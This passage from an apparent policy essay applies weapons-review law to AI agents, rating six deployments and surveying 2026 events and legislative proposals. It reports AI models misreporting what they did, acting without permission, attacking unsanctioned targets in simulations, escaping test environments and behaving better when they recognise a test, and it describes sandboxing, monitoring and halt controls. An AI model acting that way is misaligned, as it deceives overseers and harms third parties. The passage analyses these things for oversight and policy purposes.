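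Only limits that will stay in place in normal use should count. Otherwise, a company could describe strict limits to a reviewer and drop them once they became a nuisance. The bank's list of permitted accounts qualifies, because neither the agent nor a hurried clerk can switch it off. A rule that the finance manager must approve every payment counts for less, since managers may stop reading what they approve, and an instruction to the model counts for even less. A model that anyone can download has no lasting limits from outside, so it has to pass review on its own.

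### Verdicts under the two tests

The verdicts below treat deploying an agent as using it. The ICRC takes this view of autonomous weapons. It holds that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, and that the decision to attack is always a human one, whatever target the weapon later selects. Similarly, several rules in the treaty on mines apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine.

A system fails the narrow test only if no use of it would be safe for third parties, and it fails the broad test if its operator cannot reliably confine it in normal use. No court has applied either test to civil software, so the verdicts here are a reconstruction of how the tests would apply.

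| Deployment | Can it be directed? | Can its effects be limited? | Who bears a failure? | Narrow test | Broad test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant without tools | Mostly | Yes, apart from what users do with the text | Mainly the user | Passes | Passes |
| Invoice agent with a payment list and a cap | To listed accounts, but not always to genuine bills | Yes for money, less so for emails | Mainly the company | Passes | Passes if its emails are restricted too |
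| Coding agent with open internet access | Usually | No | The company, its customers and strangers | Passes | Fails if it works unwatched with access to live systems |
| Security-testing agent on a client's live systems | Not reliably | Only by a boundary outside the agent | The client, its customers and strangers | Passes | Fails without such a boundary and live supervision |
| Model that anyone can download | Not by its developer | Not by its developer | Possibly anyone | Passes | Depends on its abilities |
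| Weapon steered by a general model | Not reliably | Only by restricting where and when it operates | Civilians | Passes | Fails |

All six pass the narrow test, because each has at least one harmless use. The argument can therefore rule something out only under the broad test.

The argument does not rule out the chat assistant, because its words reach only the person who asked for them, and that person decides what to do next. Someone who follows its bad legal advice may lose money, but they chose to use it. A jailbroken assistant can help a criminal hurt strangers, but the criminal is directing it successfully. If it can give real help with a biological weapon, the developer has a strong reason to restrict it because of the danger of that help, rather than because of any failure to direct the assistant.

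The invoice agent passes mainly because the bank enforces its limits and the company bears most of the loss from a mistaken payment. Its emails could still reveal personal details, so the company would have to restrict them too, for example by having a person read any that don't follow a fixed wording.

The coding agent is harder to judge. Most coding runs harm nobody, but an agent on the open internet reads strangers' text, and it can send private data anywhere or publish code that other people will install. If it also holds the passwords to a live system, it can do the kind of damage that PocketOS suffered. Unlike the company with the invoice agent, this agent's operator cannot calculate the most it could lose in a week. The operator can fix this by giving the agent a copy of the system to work on, limiting it to a short list of websites, and having a colleague check its changes before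 they go live. The argument therefore rules out a common way of using coding agents, but not every way.

A security-testing agent has less room for error because its job is to break into computers, and if it mistakes the target, it breaks into somebody else's. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists escapes from test environments at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Developers have responded partly by choosing their users. OpenAI reserved the most powerful cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This helps against criminals but does little to stop agents from exceeding their task, since the British institute's agents attacked strangers even though the institute meant well.

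To pass, the tester would need a network that blocks every address except the client's, and a person watching who can stop the run. Even then, the client's live systems hold data about customers who never agreed to the test. Testing an isolated copy would avoid most of the risk to them, but the tester might miss faults that exist only in the live system.

A downloadable model resembles a biological weapon in that it can't be recalled once released. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained a delay to one such model by saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", Samaa TV reported. (A model's weights are its trained parameters.) But the file does not spread harm unless somebody runs it, and a careful company could run its invoice agent on one. Releasing a model is closer to selling a weapon than to firing it, and states have separate rules for sales, such as the Arms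 Trade Treaty.

The argument can still cover a release if the developer's choice to publish counts as the use. Normal circumstances would then include people removing the refusal training, so the developer should judge the model as if it had none. A model that could give little help with serious crime would pass, but GPT-6 Astra would fail because OpenAI classes it as potentially able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data could change the verdict for some subjects, because filtering held up well against retraining in O'Brien and colleagues' tests.

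The weapon is the only one of the six that the law of war governs directly. Its user has to judge every possible strike in advance, so the ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to targets whose legal status will probably stay the same until the strike. A warship meets that condition, but people generally do not, because their status can depend on motive. For example, a civilian who steals arms from a base may be helping the enemy or may just want to sell them.

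A weapon controlled by a general model would have a real advantage over one that relies on a radar signature, because it could notice things such as soldiers trying to surrender. But the user still could not forecast what the model would do, and an enemy would try to deceive it, perhaps by displaying text for it to read. Because mistakes would kill people, the tolerable failure rate is far lower than any that tests of agents support. The weapon would pass the narrow test if, say, it could attack only warships in an otherwise empty stretch of ocean and carried too little fuel to leave.

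In February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to remove safeguards that keep its Claude models out of autonomous weapons, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic CEO Amodei proposes government authority to block risky AI models*. But it sells Claude models for office work.

### Review before use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". It can therefore approve a weapon for some uses only, such as at sea but not in towns. The government that wants the weapon conducts the review itself. The Protocol does not prescribe a procedure or require the state to publish its findings, so outsiders can rarely check them.

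A civil counterpart would require the operator to explain, before switching an agent on, what job it will do, who will be able to send it text, and which accounts, machines and people it may act on. The operator would also describe the worst the agent could do if it ignored every instruction, how soon somebody would notice, who would bear the loss, and whether they had agreed to the risk. Finally, the operator would list the changes, such as a new model or an extra tool, that would require a fresh review.

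The company with the invoice agent could answer all these questions in a page or two. The operator of the coding agent would get stuck describing the worst case, which is a good reason to ask about it.

Existing and proposed rules mostly address developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares American state bills with foreign approaches and finds several measures in common, including written safety frameworks for severe harms, public disclosure of those frameworks, and risk assessments. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, saying developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It described full safety cases as an aspiration. Like Article 36, the proposal covers development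 as well as use, but it would not settle whether an accounts department should let its agent edit the supplier list.

A review that relies on testing the model has another weakness. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that tests give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because real tasks may bring out abilities that the test tasks did not. Safeguards must therefore allow for more ability than the tests revealed, and nobody can say exactly how much more. A reviewer can rely more on limits that hold whatever the model can do, such as the bank's cap.

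### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI treated scope as a condition of release when, in September 2026, it cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported for the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would proceed without asking the user's permission, and at times it turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was not reliable enough to release.

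The two faults make each other worse, because an operator cannot repair damage that the agent conceals.

OpenAI treated the fault as fixable. It planned to keep the same base model and improve its behaviour, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The episode is therefore closer to a product recall than to a state giving up a weapon. The older GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale. Jackson (2026) points out in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that on the day the news broke, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had "conducted a range of unsanctioned attack activities" in simulations, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had said were real.

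Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should make it, because each has a financial incentive to release its best model and its rivals may be less cautious. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), companies had already reached different judgements in August, when OpenAI paused some work on safety grounds days after Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were good enough to continue.

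On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current safeguards for its models at three stages. OpenAI contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and adds protections against misuse and misalignment when it releases them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, after the Hugging Face breach showed that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI trains models offline, and work stops automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, adds that staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

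These measures address both parts of the rule. Testing and training are meant to improve the model's aim, while isolation and a quick halt limit its effects. But software can do a lot in 35 seconds, and the 35 seconds start only after somebody has noticed a problem.

According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI is also letting four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. That makes the review easier to trust, although OpenAI still decides what to release.

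### Permission by test or ban by category

Two proposals in the United States would take some of these decisions away from the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

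The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would instead outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Amodei's plan resembles Article 36 because permission depends on the result of a review. The bill is more like the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines, which bans the whole category regardless of how carefully an army would use them.

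Critics doubt both Amodei and his method. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In response to Amodei's earlier essay, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) had already asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A law that lets the government block training partly answers Karpf's objection but not Sacks's, because costly audits could still burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. An earlier Anthropic plan exempted smaller developers. Quartz (2026) reported that it would apply only to firms with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, and only to models trained with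 more than a set amount of computation.

The details of a testing law matter. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a different proposal for compulsory federal tests because the evaluator could not block a release and the developer could go ahead if the tests missed a deadline. Permission would then depend on whether the agency had enough staff to finish in time. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

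A ban on a whole category of systems avoids that problem, because a system cannot escape it by behaving well for an examiner, but the category is hard to define. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that Sanders' bill would cover systems already in use. If so, the bill is too broad in the same way as a strict reading of the broad test, which would rule out much ordinary artillery. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

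Neither proposal tests whether an operator can keep a system to its task. Amodei's would regulate the developers of the most powerful models, but the coding agent's operator could keep giving it live passwords. A ban based on a system's traits would apply even to a well-confined system, and would not apply to a weaker one, however badly its operator had set it up.

Congress has passed neither. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects legislation to become more likely when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, although the White House may resist.
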